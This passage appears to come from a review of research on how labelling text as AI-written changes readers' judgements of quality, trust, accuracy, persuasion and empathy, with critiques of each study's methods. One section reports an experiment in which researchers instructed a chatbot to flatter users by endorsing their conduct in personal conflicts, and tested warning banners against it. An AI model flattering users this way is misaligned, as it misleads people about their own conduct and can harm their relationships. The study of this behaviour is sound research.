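Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether readers act on their lower ratings. All 654 participants read a biography of the fiction writer Jason Brown and then part of a story that GPT-4 had written in his style. Half believed that Brown had written it, while the rest were told that ChatGPT had. The story broke off in the middle, and the researchers asked participants how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, or how many minutes they would spend typing out a text, to read the end. A random draw then set the amount required, and people who had offered at least that much had to give it, so it made sense to answer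 honestly.

The AI label lowered an index of story quality by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest drops in authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But average offers for the story's ending differed by only 0.2 cents in money and 0.04 minutes in time. About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Within this group, those shown the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those shown the human label, yet offered about as much for the ending.

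The study can't fully support the conclusion that the label lowered people's ratings but not the value they placed on the story. A rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. If the label's effect on ratings carried over to offers at the same rate, offers would fall by about 1.3 cents (0.28 × 4.8). The study could rule out only effects larger than 0.18 standard deviations, and 1.3 cents is smaller than that unless people's offers were unusually alike, so it could have missed some loss of value. The result also may not apply to someone deciding whether to buy a book, because readers who are halfway through a story may want to know how it ends whoever wrote it.

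### Do the fiction studies disagree?

*Know Your Author* found no reliable penalty for short fiction. From its averages and the spread of its ratings, the difference between the AI and human labels works out at a d of −0.14. Beside the other two studies that credited identical stories to different authors, it looks less like an exception:

| Study | AI author | Human author | People | Label effect, in standard deviations |
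|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* | ChatGPT or "an advanced AI model" | Usually "a participant in a prior study" | 27,491 | −0.24 |
| Abel and Johnson | ChatGPT | Jason Brown, an acclaimed writer | 654 | −0.28 |
| *Know Your Author* | Claude, "specialized in creative writing" | J. Taylor, a "short fiction writer" | 160 | −0.14 |

The last row counts only the people who saw one of the two labels. Because there were so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.17, which includes zero, the pooled effect of −0.24 and a small advantage for the AI. If the true effect were −0.24, an experiment of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 270 people under each label. The null result is therefore weak evidence against a penalty, and the three estimates are compatible.

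When an effect is this small, the choice of analysis can also affect whether it is significant. In the first of the sixteen experiments, the penalty was significant when the researchers averaged over all six poems, but not in a second analysis that in effect estimated it for one combination of topic and perspective.

Differences in wording could still account for part of the gap. The label in *Know Your Author* presented Claude as a specialist, which may have reassured some readers. Abel and Johnson compared an AI with an established author whose biography everyone had just read, so part of their effect comes from his prestige. The texts also differed. *Know Your Author* used two cheerful summer stories of about 200 words, and readers may not care much who wrote something so short.

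Studies also differ in whether raters can compare AI and human writing directly. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), readers marked down AI-written synopses when they could see which were by AI and which by people. Other readers were told that every synopsis was by an AI, although people had written half of them. These readers gave lower marks for readability and understandability, but some of their other judgements became more favourable, perhaps because the writing was better than they expected from a machine. Direct comparison may help explain the large effects in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, where participants chose between texts side by side. It can't be the whole explanation, because participants in *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* also compared texts side by side and hardly reacted to the source.

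### Effort, authenticity or a preference for people

The same text can seem worse when it is labelled as AI-written, possibly because readers treat effort as a sign of quality, a habit that psychologists call the *effort heuristic*. In *Know Your Author*, readers thought the human author had spent far longer on the story than the AI. Among people who saw the AI label, those who guessed a longer writing time tended to enjoy the story more, with a correlation of 0.37 between enjoyment and the logarithm of the guessed time. The correlation was 0.33 in each of the other two groups.

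Another possibility is that readers want a story to be authentic, a genuine expression of someone's experience or feeling, and don't believe an AI can provide this. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* favours this explanation, and the drop in authenticity that Abel and Johnson measured fits it. If it is right, the penalty might be expected to grow when the author's own experience seems to matter more, for example in a first-person or emotional piece. The sixteen experiments included tests of both, and neither changed the penalty consistently. Perhaps readers expect sincerity from all creative writing, or perhaps authenticity isn't the reason for the penalty.

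A third explanation is that readers rate texts more highly when they know people wrote them, but aren't biased against AI. It is based on an experiment by Zhang and Gosline (2023), which *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* cites as a predecessor. In the experiment, 1,203 people rated advertisements and campaign messages written by professional writers, by GPT-4, or by one working from the other's draft. Knowing the source raised the ratings of the purely human texts but didn't significantly change the ratings of the others.

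This explanation describes who gains or loses from the labels, while the first two describe why. For example, readers could favour people because they admire effort, or penalise AI because they miss authenticity.

This result, like any split between penalty and bonus, depends on what raters believed before they saw a label. In one condition, Zhang and Gosline told participants about the four ways of producing the texts, but not which one had produced the text they were rating. A participant who thought all four equally likely would put the chance that AI was involved at three in four. If that participant simply prefers purely human writing, the mixture formula in the previous section predicts a bonus for the human label three times as large as the penalty for the AI label. With about 100 people in each group, the larger effect could easily be significant while the smaller one was not.

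Participants in another condition read nothing about humans or AI before rating the texts. But their instructions said that the researchers had "generated" the advertisements, a word that may have suggested AI. Participants who learned the source also knew that the human texts came from professionals at a leading consulting firm, so some of the bonus may have been for expertise.

Raters' starting beliefs could also reconcile two conflicting results. Hazra and colleagues found that the human label changed behaviour, while Li and colleagues found that learning a writer had worked alone made no significant difference. The editors in the first study had just answered questions about using AI for writing, so those who didn't know the source had good reason to suspect AI use. The raters in the second study knew only that crowd workers had submitted the pieces. Many probably assumed the workers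 had written them alone, so being told this would have changed little.

### Why mediation does not settle it

Researchers often try to find the reason for a label effect with a *mediation analysis*, which divides the effect into a part that passes through some measured belief and a part that does not:

total label effect = a × b + direct effect

Here a is the change in the belief caused by the label, and b is the difference in rating associated with one extra point of that belief among people who saw the same label. *The authenticity penalty* reports a total effect of −0.327, of which −0.292 passes through perceived authenticity, leaving −0.034. Since b was 0.611, the AI label must have lowered perceived authenticity by about 0.48 points. Authenticity appears to account for nearly 90% of the penalty.

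Random assignment supports only the first step of that argument, that the label changed how authentic people found the writing. Readers weren't randomly assigned to find it authentic, so b, the link between authenticity and quality ratings, is only a correlation. A reader who enjoys a story for some other reason may call it authentic afterwards. If the label made people like a story less overall, and they rated both its authenticity and its quality from that general impression, authenticity could appear to explain most of the penalty without having caused any of it.

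The data show signs of this problem. In one experiment, the researchers also asked how human and meaningful the writing seemed, how much emotion it stirred and how much effort had gone into it. The label changed every one of these judgements, and each of them, like authenticity, could by itself account for enough of the penalty to make the remainder insignificant. The researchers settled on authenticity because it did so in all eight experiments that measured it, and because it still predicted ratings after they accounted for the other judgements. These results make authenticity a good candidate for a direct test, but they don't show that the other judgements follow from it.

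An analysis in *Know Your Author* estimates that, for one of its two stories, the AI label lowered enjoyment by 0.99 points by making readers think the story took less time to write. Yet the label's total effect on enjoyment was close to zero, so the analysis also estimates that the label directly raised enjoyment by 1.11 points. It seems more likely that people who enjoyed the story guessed that it took longer to write, in which case the 0.99 points aren't an effect of perceived effort. It's also possible that both effects are real and nearly cancel out.

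A better test would vary the supposed cause directly. To test effort, an experimenter could credit the same story to a person who spent ten minutes on it, a person who spent three days, an AI that produced it in seconds, or an AI whose user spent three days rejecting and revising drafts. If effort explains the penalty, more time should raise ratings for both the person and the AI, and the gap between them should shrink when the times match. To test authenticity, the experimenter could keep the author and the time the same and tell raters either that the story came from the author's own life or that a client had ordered it.

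A test of favouritism needs raters who start with the same belief about the source. The experimenter could tell all the raters that a coin toss would decide whether they read a human-written or an AI-written story, then reveal the result to only half of them. If raters accept the even odds and simply prefer human writing, the human label should raise ratings by as much as the AI label lowers them. A clearly larger rise would be evidence of favouritism.

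The effort and authenticity tests could still interfere with each other. Readers who learn that someone spent three days on a story may also find it more sincere, so the experimenter would have to measure beliefs about both effort and sincerity and check that the description changed only the intended one.

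## Ratings of trust and accuracy

Suppose the clinic asks its worried patient, "Do you trust this reply?" The patient may say no because the explanation about the blood sample sounds wrong. Even if it sounds right, they may say no because they think less of a doctor who let an AI answer, or because they distrust the AI system whatever it wrote this time. Someone who says no for any of these reasons may still follow the reply's advice to go to the emergency department if their heartbeat becomes irregular.

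The word "trust" can refer to belief that a text is accurate, trust in the person who sent it, or trust in the system that produced it. Researchers also use trust ratings as a stand-in for a text's effect on people's opinions and actions. A single score can mix several of these. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), for example, defines a trustworthy post as one whose source seems honest and whose content seems credible. An honest person can post something false, so if a label lowers this score, we can't tell whether readers doubt the person or the post.

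### Belief that the text is accurate

Wang and colleagues showed British adults a news article that looked like a BBC News page and described universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The ChatGPT label made the article seem slightly less accurate and lowered interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a 4-point scale. It did not significantly change support for the policy or concern about misinformation in online news.

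*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the label "AI-generated" made readers rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The researchers who ran it thought readers took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work.

In a spring 2024 experiment in China, 433 people each read eight short posts on food safety and disease prevention, written in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 had written all eight, basing four on expert-checked facts and four on rumours that experts had debunked. Each post randomly appeared with or without a red notice saying that it had been detected as AI-generated. Participants knew that some of the posts were wrong, and they rated the credibility of each from 1 to 5. The notice lowered ratings of the true posts by 0.21 points and raised ratings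 of the false ones by about 0.71 points, a figure implied by the reported coefficients. The gap between ratings of true and false posts therefore shrank by about 0.92 points.

Averaging ratings over true and false posts would hide this effect. In an equal mix of the two, the notice would raise average credibility by 0.25 points, which would look like a gain in trust. If 77% of the posts were true, the rise for false posts and the fall for true posts would cancel out, and the average would not change even though readers had become worse at telling true posts from false ones.

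A crossover like this is also harder to correct than a uniform penalty. If a label took 0.2 points off every text's rating, a company comparing labelled answers would still rank them correctly, and could add the 0.2 back to recover the true level. But when a label narrows the gap between true and false texts, the ratings become less useful for telling them apart. If the gap halves, the company needs about four times as many ratings to detect it with the same confidence. A study of credibility should therefore include texts known to be false and report the label effect separately for true and false texts.

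The researchers suggest that readers think of machines as objective, which raises ratings of false claims that sound factual, but also as cold and unable to explain things well, which lowers ratings of true ones. A simpler possibility is that the notice made people less sure of their judgement, which would pull both kinds of rating toward the middle of the scale. This would produce the same crossover, because the researchers had kept only true posts that an earlier group of readers scored above 3.5 and false ones that the group scored between 1.5 and 2.5. Eight posts are also too few to show how common the pattern is, and it didn't appear in the headline experiment.

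### Trust in research summaries

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested readers who could judge a text on its merits. They recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning and asked each to rate three abstracts of research papers. One was the original, one was the original after editing by a small language model, and one was the model's own summary of a paper. The researchers told 36 of the participants where each abstract came from and asked the other 33 to guess. Average trust, on a scale from −2 to 2, was as follows:

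| Abstract | Source not disclosed | Source disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure itself raises trust, even in abstracts written entirely by the model. But trust in those abstracts rose by only 0.03 points. They base their conclusion on 0.54 being significantly different from zero and 0.51 not being so, which doesn't show that the two figures differ from each other.

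Trust did rise for the other two kinds of abstract, by 0.40 and 0.55 points. If those increases are real, readers may have felt reassured to learn that a person had written or at least drafted the text. But the groups were small, and the readers who had to guess the source were not a neutral comparison. Their written comments show that they were looking for signs of AI, and they thought a model had likely been involved in all three kinds of abstract. Disclosure may have raised trust partly by removing this suspicion.

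Among raters who guessed an abstract's authorship, trust didn't depend significantly on their guess. This is weak evidence that beliefs about authorship don't affect trust, because these raters attributed only 10 of 98 abstracts entirely to a model.

The trust score also combines several meanings of "trust". It averages ratings of six statements, including that the abstract is plausible, that it is of high quality and that the reader trusts the research behind it. A reader could trust the research and still think the model had summarised it badly.

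### Trust in the sender

When someone says they used AI, readers may judge the person as well as the text. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that disclosing AI use consistently lowered trust in whoever disclosed it. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives drops of 16%, 18% and 20% as examples and reports that softer wording didn't help. People lost even more trust if they kept quiet and someone else later exposed them. According to Akpinar and colleagues, the drop was smaller among people who liked AI or thought it was accurate.

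Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a drop in *perceived legitimacy*, the sense that someone's conduct is proper for the situation. Most people expect managers to write their own letters and teachers to do their own marking. When they learn that someone used AI instead, they see that this expectation has been broken and become less willing to rely on that person. Trust could fall in this way even if the work is just as good.

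A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026), divides legitimacy into three judgements. People first notice that using AI is unusual. This prompts them to ask whether the person who used it is committed to the job and is being authentic, and doubts about either reduce trust.

In one experiment, 94 Americans imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some participants saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the rest saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in the director was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. Because the sample was small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87 standard deviations. Participants who saw the disclosure also rated the director as less committed and less authentic, and the director's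 methods as less typical.

The proposed order of these judgements is much less certain. It comes from a mediation analysis of experiments in which only the disclosure was varied, and Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that this can't establish it.

Their other evidence comes from written interviews about a manager who screens job applicants with ChatGPT, and the questions partly suggested the answers. The researchers told participants that moral legitimacy means doing things that are right "and sincere", then asked how the manager might have violated it. ChatGPT scored the answers as mostly about authenticity, a concept that includes sincerity. The analysis also left out the 54 of 130 people who had no concerns about the manager's conduct.

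A better test would vary how normal AI use seems. If the penalty begins with surprise, it should be smaller when people know that the practice is common. Wang and colleagues came close to running this test. Before reading the article, half of their participants read a short text saying, among other things, that online news media had begun to use generative AI. Based on the published estimates, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among participants who hadn't read this text and by about 0.08 among those who had. This fits the legitimacy explanation, although Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite and measured the perceived accuracy of an article rather than trust in a person.

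### What kind of message it is

If legitimacy matters, the penalty should also depend on what people expect from a particular kind of writing. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* provides some evidence. Its 261 Japanese participants rated the supposed writers of texts before and after learning AI's stated share of the work, giving 990 pairs of ratings. The texts covered six kinds of writing, including encyclopedia entries, campaign speeches, diary entries and letters to friends.

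The larger the share credited to AI, the further the writer's ratings fell. Raters answered six questions each on trustworthiness, caring and competence, giving each quality a total between −18 and 18. Disclosure lowered trustworthiness by 2.0 points more and caring by 3.1 points more in social messages, such as letters of thanks or encouragement, than in factual descriptions, but it lowered competence by 1.9 points less. The researchers' model implies that perceived competence still fell on average in social messages, although they describe this result as AI use boosting it.

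Readers' comments suggest why. One reader doubted the sincerity of an apology letter after learning that AI had contributed just 10% of it. In 103 of 929 comments, readers complained that the author had put in too little effort or left too much to AI, usually when AI's stated share was at least half. In 183 comments, they found the use of AI acceptable or said it made no difference, mostly when the share was below half. These complaints about sincerity and effort resemble the concerns about authenticity and commitment that Schilke and Reimann describe. However, people wrote the comments to justify ratings they had just changed, and a demand effect may have affected both the ratings and the comments.

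Norms also differ between countries and industries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews evidence on disclosure and trust from American, Dutch and British samples, and notes that disclosure in advertising had both positive and negative effects. The Japanese results add another country, but the penalty may not be the same everywhere.

### Trust in the system

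Users of a chatbot have no human sender to judge, so a label can only change what they think of the system and its answers. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, which here meant treating whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. A banner above the chat gave one of three messages, or was absent:

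- The basic banner said that the chatbot was an AI, not a human.
- The second warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong.
- The third added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no detectable effect on trust or any other measure. Most people who open a chatbot already know it is an AI, so this result is little evidence of how people would react to learning that an AI had written something they thought was written by a human.

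The two warnings slightly lowered trust in the system. Moral trust fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the second banner and 0.16 with the third, and trust in the chatbot's performance fell by 0.11 with each. Users who saw these warnings also found the chatbot less objective and were less inclined to use it again. But they felt just as understood and cared for as users who saw no banner, which may help explain why the warnings seemed to do little to protect them from its flattery.

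### Does the text still persuade?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* measured people's support for a policy before and after they read a message in favour of it. It covered four policies that few people had firm views on, such as importing medicines and paying student athletes. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 1.04 points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

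The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.89 points to a gain of 0.80. The AI label could therefore have removed up to about 30% of the message's effect, but it's very unlikely to have removed most of it. The difference between the AI label and no label was almost exactly zero. That comparison is a weaker test of whether people resist AI persuasion, because 31% of those who saw no label already thought an AI had written the message, but it is more relevant to laws that would require labels only on AI-generated text.

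Older participants were an exception, as they were less persuaded by an AI than by a human expert. The researchers also suggest that the messages may have stayed persuasive despite the AI label because of their style. GPT-4o had argued from evidence and expert endorsement, and a reader can accept such an argument without trusting its author. A personal story might lose more of its persuasiveness when readers know that it didn't happen to anyone.

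### Do ratings overstate the effect on behaviour?

Four experiments measured both a rating and something closer to influence or behaviour, so they allow a direct check on whether people who mark AI down in surveys then carry on as before. Abel and Johnson's, described in the previous section, is the only one in which people had to give up money or time.

| Experiment | Effect of the label on ratings | Effect on influence or behaviour |
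|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, AI label against none | Accuracy −0.163 on a 5-point scale | Support for the policy −0.022 on a 5-point scale |
| *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, AI label against human label | No significant change in accuracy | Change in support −1.04 on a 100-point scale |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, strongest warning against none | Trust in performance −0.11 standard deviations | Belief in being right −0.09 standard deviations |
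| Abel and Johnson, AI author against human author | Story quality −0.28 standard deviations | Offers for the ending differed by 0.2 cents out of 50 |

Wang and colleagues report the clearest gap between the label's effect on accuracy ratings and its effect on support. They estimate the effects at roughly 0.15 and 0.02 standard deviations, a difference too large to be due to chance. But they asked about support only once, after people had read the article. If the article hadn't changed anyone's mind, the label couldn't have reduced its influence.

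In the experiment on policy messages, the text clearly persuaded people, but the label did not significantly change the ratings or how much the text persuaded them.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that warnings change how people see an AI without reducing its influence, but their figures support this less firmly than the paper's title suggests. The strongest warning reduced trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, but the two effects are practically the same size.

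The researchers had also decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations or more. For participants' belief that they were right, the confidence intervals for the two warnings extended to benefits of 0.19 and 0.20, so the result is inconclusive by that standard. The evidence that warnings were ineffective is stronger for willingness to apologise or make amends, where the strongest warning could have helped by at most 0.09. But participants only stated their intentions straight after the chat, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. Every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much influence the chatbot had for a warning to undo.

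Abel and Johnson's experiment was too small to rule out a modest drop in what readers would pay. Together, the four experiments make it plausible that labels change ratings more than behaviour, but only Wang and colleagues show a clear difference between the two, and their measure of influence is the weakest of the four.

Willingness to share a text is another measure that comes closer to behaviour. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* describes an experiment in which an AI label made news headlines with images seem less credible whether or not they were about politics, but made people less willing to share them only if they were political. Predicting sharing from credibility ratings would therefore require different corrections for political and non-political headlines.

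## Ratings of empathy

The clinic's reply to the worried patient begins, "I can see why that result scared you." A rater who gives it 4 out of 5 for empathy may mean that the writer understood the patient's fear, shared it, or cared enough to want to help. Psychologists call these *cognitive empathy*, *emotional empathy*, and *motivational empathy*. In many studies, raters give one overall score and decide for themselves what it means. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," says the psychologist Mark Davis in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*.

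*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) describes feeling heard as perceiving that one is understood, validated and valued. Only someone who has received a reply can report this. Many studies instead ask outside judges to rate replies to a stranger's problem, or ask people to imagine that the problem is their own. Outside judges can say whether a reply sounds kind, but not whether it comforted the person who received it. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of 15 comparative studies. The pooled results of 13 of them favoured AI on empathy, but these studies often relied on stand-ins for the patient.

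*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) sums up the research as "two dueling effects and a paradox". People rate AI's wording as more empathetic than human wording, but they rate a text as less empathetic when they think an AI wrote it. The paradox is that people prefer to get empathy from a person even when they rate the AI's empathy higher.

### Two early experiments

Yin and her colleagues asked people to describe aloud a complex situation they were dealing with. Another participant or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, then wrote each person a reply. The researchers kept the AI's replies to the typical length of the human ones. About 455 people came back to read their reply, and the researchers told them, truly or falsely, that it came from a person or from Bing Chat. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but being told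 that a reply came from Bing Chat made people feel less heard.

A Korean statistics course, cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reanalyses the public data in a way that allows the effects of authorship and labelling to be compared. If the groups were of about equal size, Bing Chat's wording raised ratings of feeling heard by roughly 0.60 points on a 7-point scale, and the AI label lowered them by roughly 0.70, whether Bing Chat or a human wrote the reply. Accurately labelled AI and human replies therefore scored almost the same.

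The relative sizes of the label and wording effects were different for other questions. When people rated how accurately the reply captured what they had said, the AI label lowered ratings by only about 0.34 points, and Bing Chat's wording raised them by about 0.70. When they rated how connected they felt to the responder, the label lowered ratings by about 0.96 and the wording raised them by about 0.67. This makes sense, since feeling connected requires somebody to connect with, while people can check a summary against their own story whoever wrote it.

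*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) measured only the effect of the label. In its first study, 1,050 people read four exchanges between a patient and a digital health platform, on topics such as acid reflux and giving up smoking. Everyone read the same advice, but it was credited to a doctor, an AI, or both. People rated the advice 0.27 standard deviations higher on empathy and 0.28 higher on reliability when it was credited to a doctor rather than an AI, but the label made no difference to how easy they found it to understand.

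Advice credited to a doctor working with an AI scored no better than advice credited to an AI alone. The label naming both the doctor and the AI was the only true one, because ChatGPT had drafted all the advice and a doctor had edited it.

A second study, with 1,230 British adults, found the same pattern. People were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought an AI had been involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. But when the researchers offered a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, 18.5% saved it under the AI label and 19.3% under the doctor's. Saving a link requires no commitment, and some people may have been curious about the chatbot. With 410 people in each group, the study could also have missed a difference of about five percentage points.

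### Understanding, sharing and caring

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this label effect. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own and received AI-written replies labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. Participants rated the replies as more empathetic and supportive under the human label, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The effect held for short and long replies, different response delays, and several language models.

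In one part of the research described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the team prompted the AI to stress a particular kind of empathy. Participants rated replies that stressed understanding almost the same whether they were labeled as human or AI. They rated replies that stressed shared feeling or concern higher under the human label. As with Yin and colleagues' question about accuracy, the label seems to matter least where readers can check the reply for themselves.

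Some participants suspected, unprompted, that the supposedly human replies had been written with AI help, and those participants rated the replies lower. Their suspicion may have lowered the ratings, or replies they found weak may have made them suspect AI help.

An AI wrote every reply in these nine studies, so they did not test whether people would have written better ones. The second experiment by Festor and colleagues put both labels on both human and AI advice about break-ups, which separated the effect of the text from the effect of the label. Its 500 participants, who were outside judges, rated the overall quality of AI-written advice 0.53 standard deviations higher than that of human-written advice. They rated advice labelled as human 0.26 standard deviations higher than advice labelled as AI.

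On cognitive empathy, the AI's advice averaged 4.17 on a 5-point scale and the human advice 3.50, and the label made no significant difference. On emotional empathy, the label made a significant difference. Advice averaged 3.41 when credited to a person and 3.08 when credited to an AI, and it made no significant difference which of them had actually written it. Festor and colleagues report the label's effect as 0.21 standard deviations, though the averages imply something closer to 0.28.

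Festor and colleagues seem to disagree with Rubin and colleagues only on motivational empathy. The AI's advice scored higher (4.28 against 3.93), but Festor and colleagues report no significant label effect. Their p-value was 0.012 and they required one below 0.01, so the result narrowly missed significance and only weakly contradicts Rubin and colleagues.

The wording of the questions may explain part of the pattern. For emotional empathy, judges had to say whether the author seemed "to experience similar emotions or situations" to the person asking for advice. That is close to asking whether the author is human, since people don't expect GPT-4 to have been through something like a break-up. Advice labelled as AI still averaged slightly above the midpoint, perhaps because judges were rating how the author came across without considering whether the author could feel anything.

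### When the label cancels the AI's lead

With honest labels, the AI's lead is the text effect plus the label effect, as in the earlier break-up advice example. In these studies, the text effect is usually positive and the label effect negative, so the label cancels the AI's lead only when the label effect is at least as large in size as the text effect.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, found a case where it is much smaller. They took 65 medical questions from a Reddit forum, each with one reply by a physician and one by ChatGPT. The 1,454 participants each read one question and one reply, imagined being the patient, and rated the reply from 1 to 5. Average empathy ratings were:

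| | Told a physician wrote it | Told a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's reply | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| Chatbot's reply | 3.65 | 3.30 |

The chatbot's replies were rated more empathetic under both labels. Even when correctly labeled, they scored 0.72 points higher (3.30 against 2.58), and ratings of quality and trust followed the same pattern.

The label effect in this table is less certain than the text effect. The researchers recruited 2,484 people and dropped those who failed their checks, one of which asked who had supposedly written the reply. That left 978 people under the physician label and 476 under the chatbot label. If the groups started out equal, the researchers dropped about 62% of the chatbot-label group and 21% of the physician-label group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than the label they saw. The text effect has a smaller problem, which is that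 another comparison in the same paper puts the chatbot's lead at 0.65 points, while the table implies about 1.02.

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, gave outside judges a human reply and a GPT-4 reply side by side. In one experiment, the human replies came from the five most compassionate of ten online participants. GPT-4's lead in compassion was 0.65 points when judges didn't know the source and 0.27 when they did, and judges chose its reply 68% and 57% of the time, respectively. In the next experiment, the human writers were volunteers from crisis helplines in Toronto. Knowing the source reduced GPT-4's lead from 0.83 to 0.38 points and the share of judges' choices that went to its reply from 74% to 62%.

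The table below shows these results on a common 5-point scale, which reduces Yin and colleagues' figures by a third. For the two experiments with side-by-side replies, the text effect is GPT-4's lead without labels, and the label effect is how much that lead drops when labels are shown. This assumes the judges without labels didn't suspect one reply of being by AI more than the other.

| Study and measure | Raters | Text effect | Label effect | AI's lead with honest labels |
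|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, feeling heard | People who received the reply | 0.40 | −0.47 | −0.07 |
| Festor and colleagues, quality of advice | Outside judges | 0.59 | −0.31 | 0.28 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, compassion, selected writers | Outside judges | 0.65 | −0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, compassion, helpline volunteers | Outside judges | 0.83 | −0.45 | 0.38 |
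| Ruben and colleagues, empathy | People imagining they were the patient | 1.02 | −0.30 | 0.72 |

The label effects are fairly similar, between 0.30 and 0.47 points, but the largest text effect is two and a half times the smallest. In these studies, whether the label cancelled the AI's lead depended mostly on how much better the AI wrote than the people it was compared with. Yin and colleagues told their human writers to make the other person feel understood, and matched the AI's replies to theirs in length. Ruben and colleagues' physicians were answering strangers on a public forum. Research assistants who didn't know who had written each reply rated how rushed it seemed, giving the physicians' replies 2.42 out of 3 and the chatbot's 1.11. The helpline volunteers had trained for telephone calls, not for writing.

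AI replies may earn some of their empathy ratings by following a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues sorted empathetic language into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling or paraphrasing what the person said. They suggest that language models have learned a well-liked template for combining these tactics and use it consistently. Ruben and colleagues' assistants likewise found more validation, reassurance and signs of listening in the chatbot's replies. People might like the template less after reading many such replies, but none of the experiments in the table tested that.

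It is unclear whether labels matter more to people who receive a reply than to those who judge it from outside. Yin and colleagues found the largest label effect in the only experiment in the table with real recipients, but that experiment also used a different measure. Comparing the published effect sizes doesn't settle the question either. Ruben and colleagues report that the actual author accounts for 60% of the otherwise unexplained variation in empathy ratings, and the figure for feeling heard in Yin and colleagues' data is under 5%. Much of that difference probably comes from the method. Ruben and colleagues seem to have analysed the average rating for each question, which smooths out disagreement between raters, whereas the figure for Yin and colleagues' data comes from individual ratings.

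### Rating a reply and choosing who sends it

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) let participants choose whose reply to read, whereas the researchers made that choice in all the experiments above. In three of its four studies, participants imagined a series of situations and, for each one, picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI". They then read and rated a reply that really came from that source.

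The fourth study used participants' own lives. People described six situations for which they would like an empathetic response and chose a source for each. The researchers then had replies written to up to two of the situations, one from each source the person had chosen, and participants rated them later. The results were as follows, with the AI's lead in points on a 7-point scale:

| Study | Human replies written by | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings |
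|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (overall) |
| 2 | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 (empathy) |
| 3 | Selected writers and helpline volunteers | 62.1% | 0.18 (empathy) |
| 4 | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 (empathy) |

In every study, people chose humans more often but rated the AI's replies higher. From the second study on, Wenger and colleagues collected separate ratings of feeling heard, and the AI led on these by nearly the same amount as on empathy. Participants also thought the AI had put in more effort, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people mark AI down for not trying.

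People mildly preferred humans. In the fourth study, 48% of people chose a human for most of their situations, 26% chose the AI for most, and 26% split evenly. The first three studies may understate or blur the preference, because someone choosing between two decks of cards sixteen or twenty times is likely to try both.

The ratings also need careful interpretation because people rated only replies from the source they had chosen. Someone who chose the AI after a bad day at work and a human after a bereavement, for example, would be comparing replies to different problems. People who always chose the same source are excluded from the comparison. In the fourth study, this removed 21 of the 140 people who came back, including anyone who wanted nothing to do with the AI. The AI's higher ratings therefore come only from people who were willing to try both.

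Raters may also judge a weaker reply more harshly when they see it next to a stronger one. The third study used the replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected, also with accurate labels. The AI's lead, converted to a 5-point scale, was only about 0.12, compared with 0.27 and 0.38 when raters saw both replies together. However, the measures and participants also differed.

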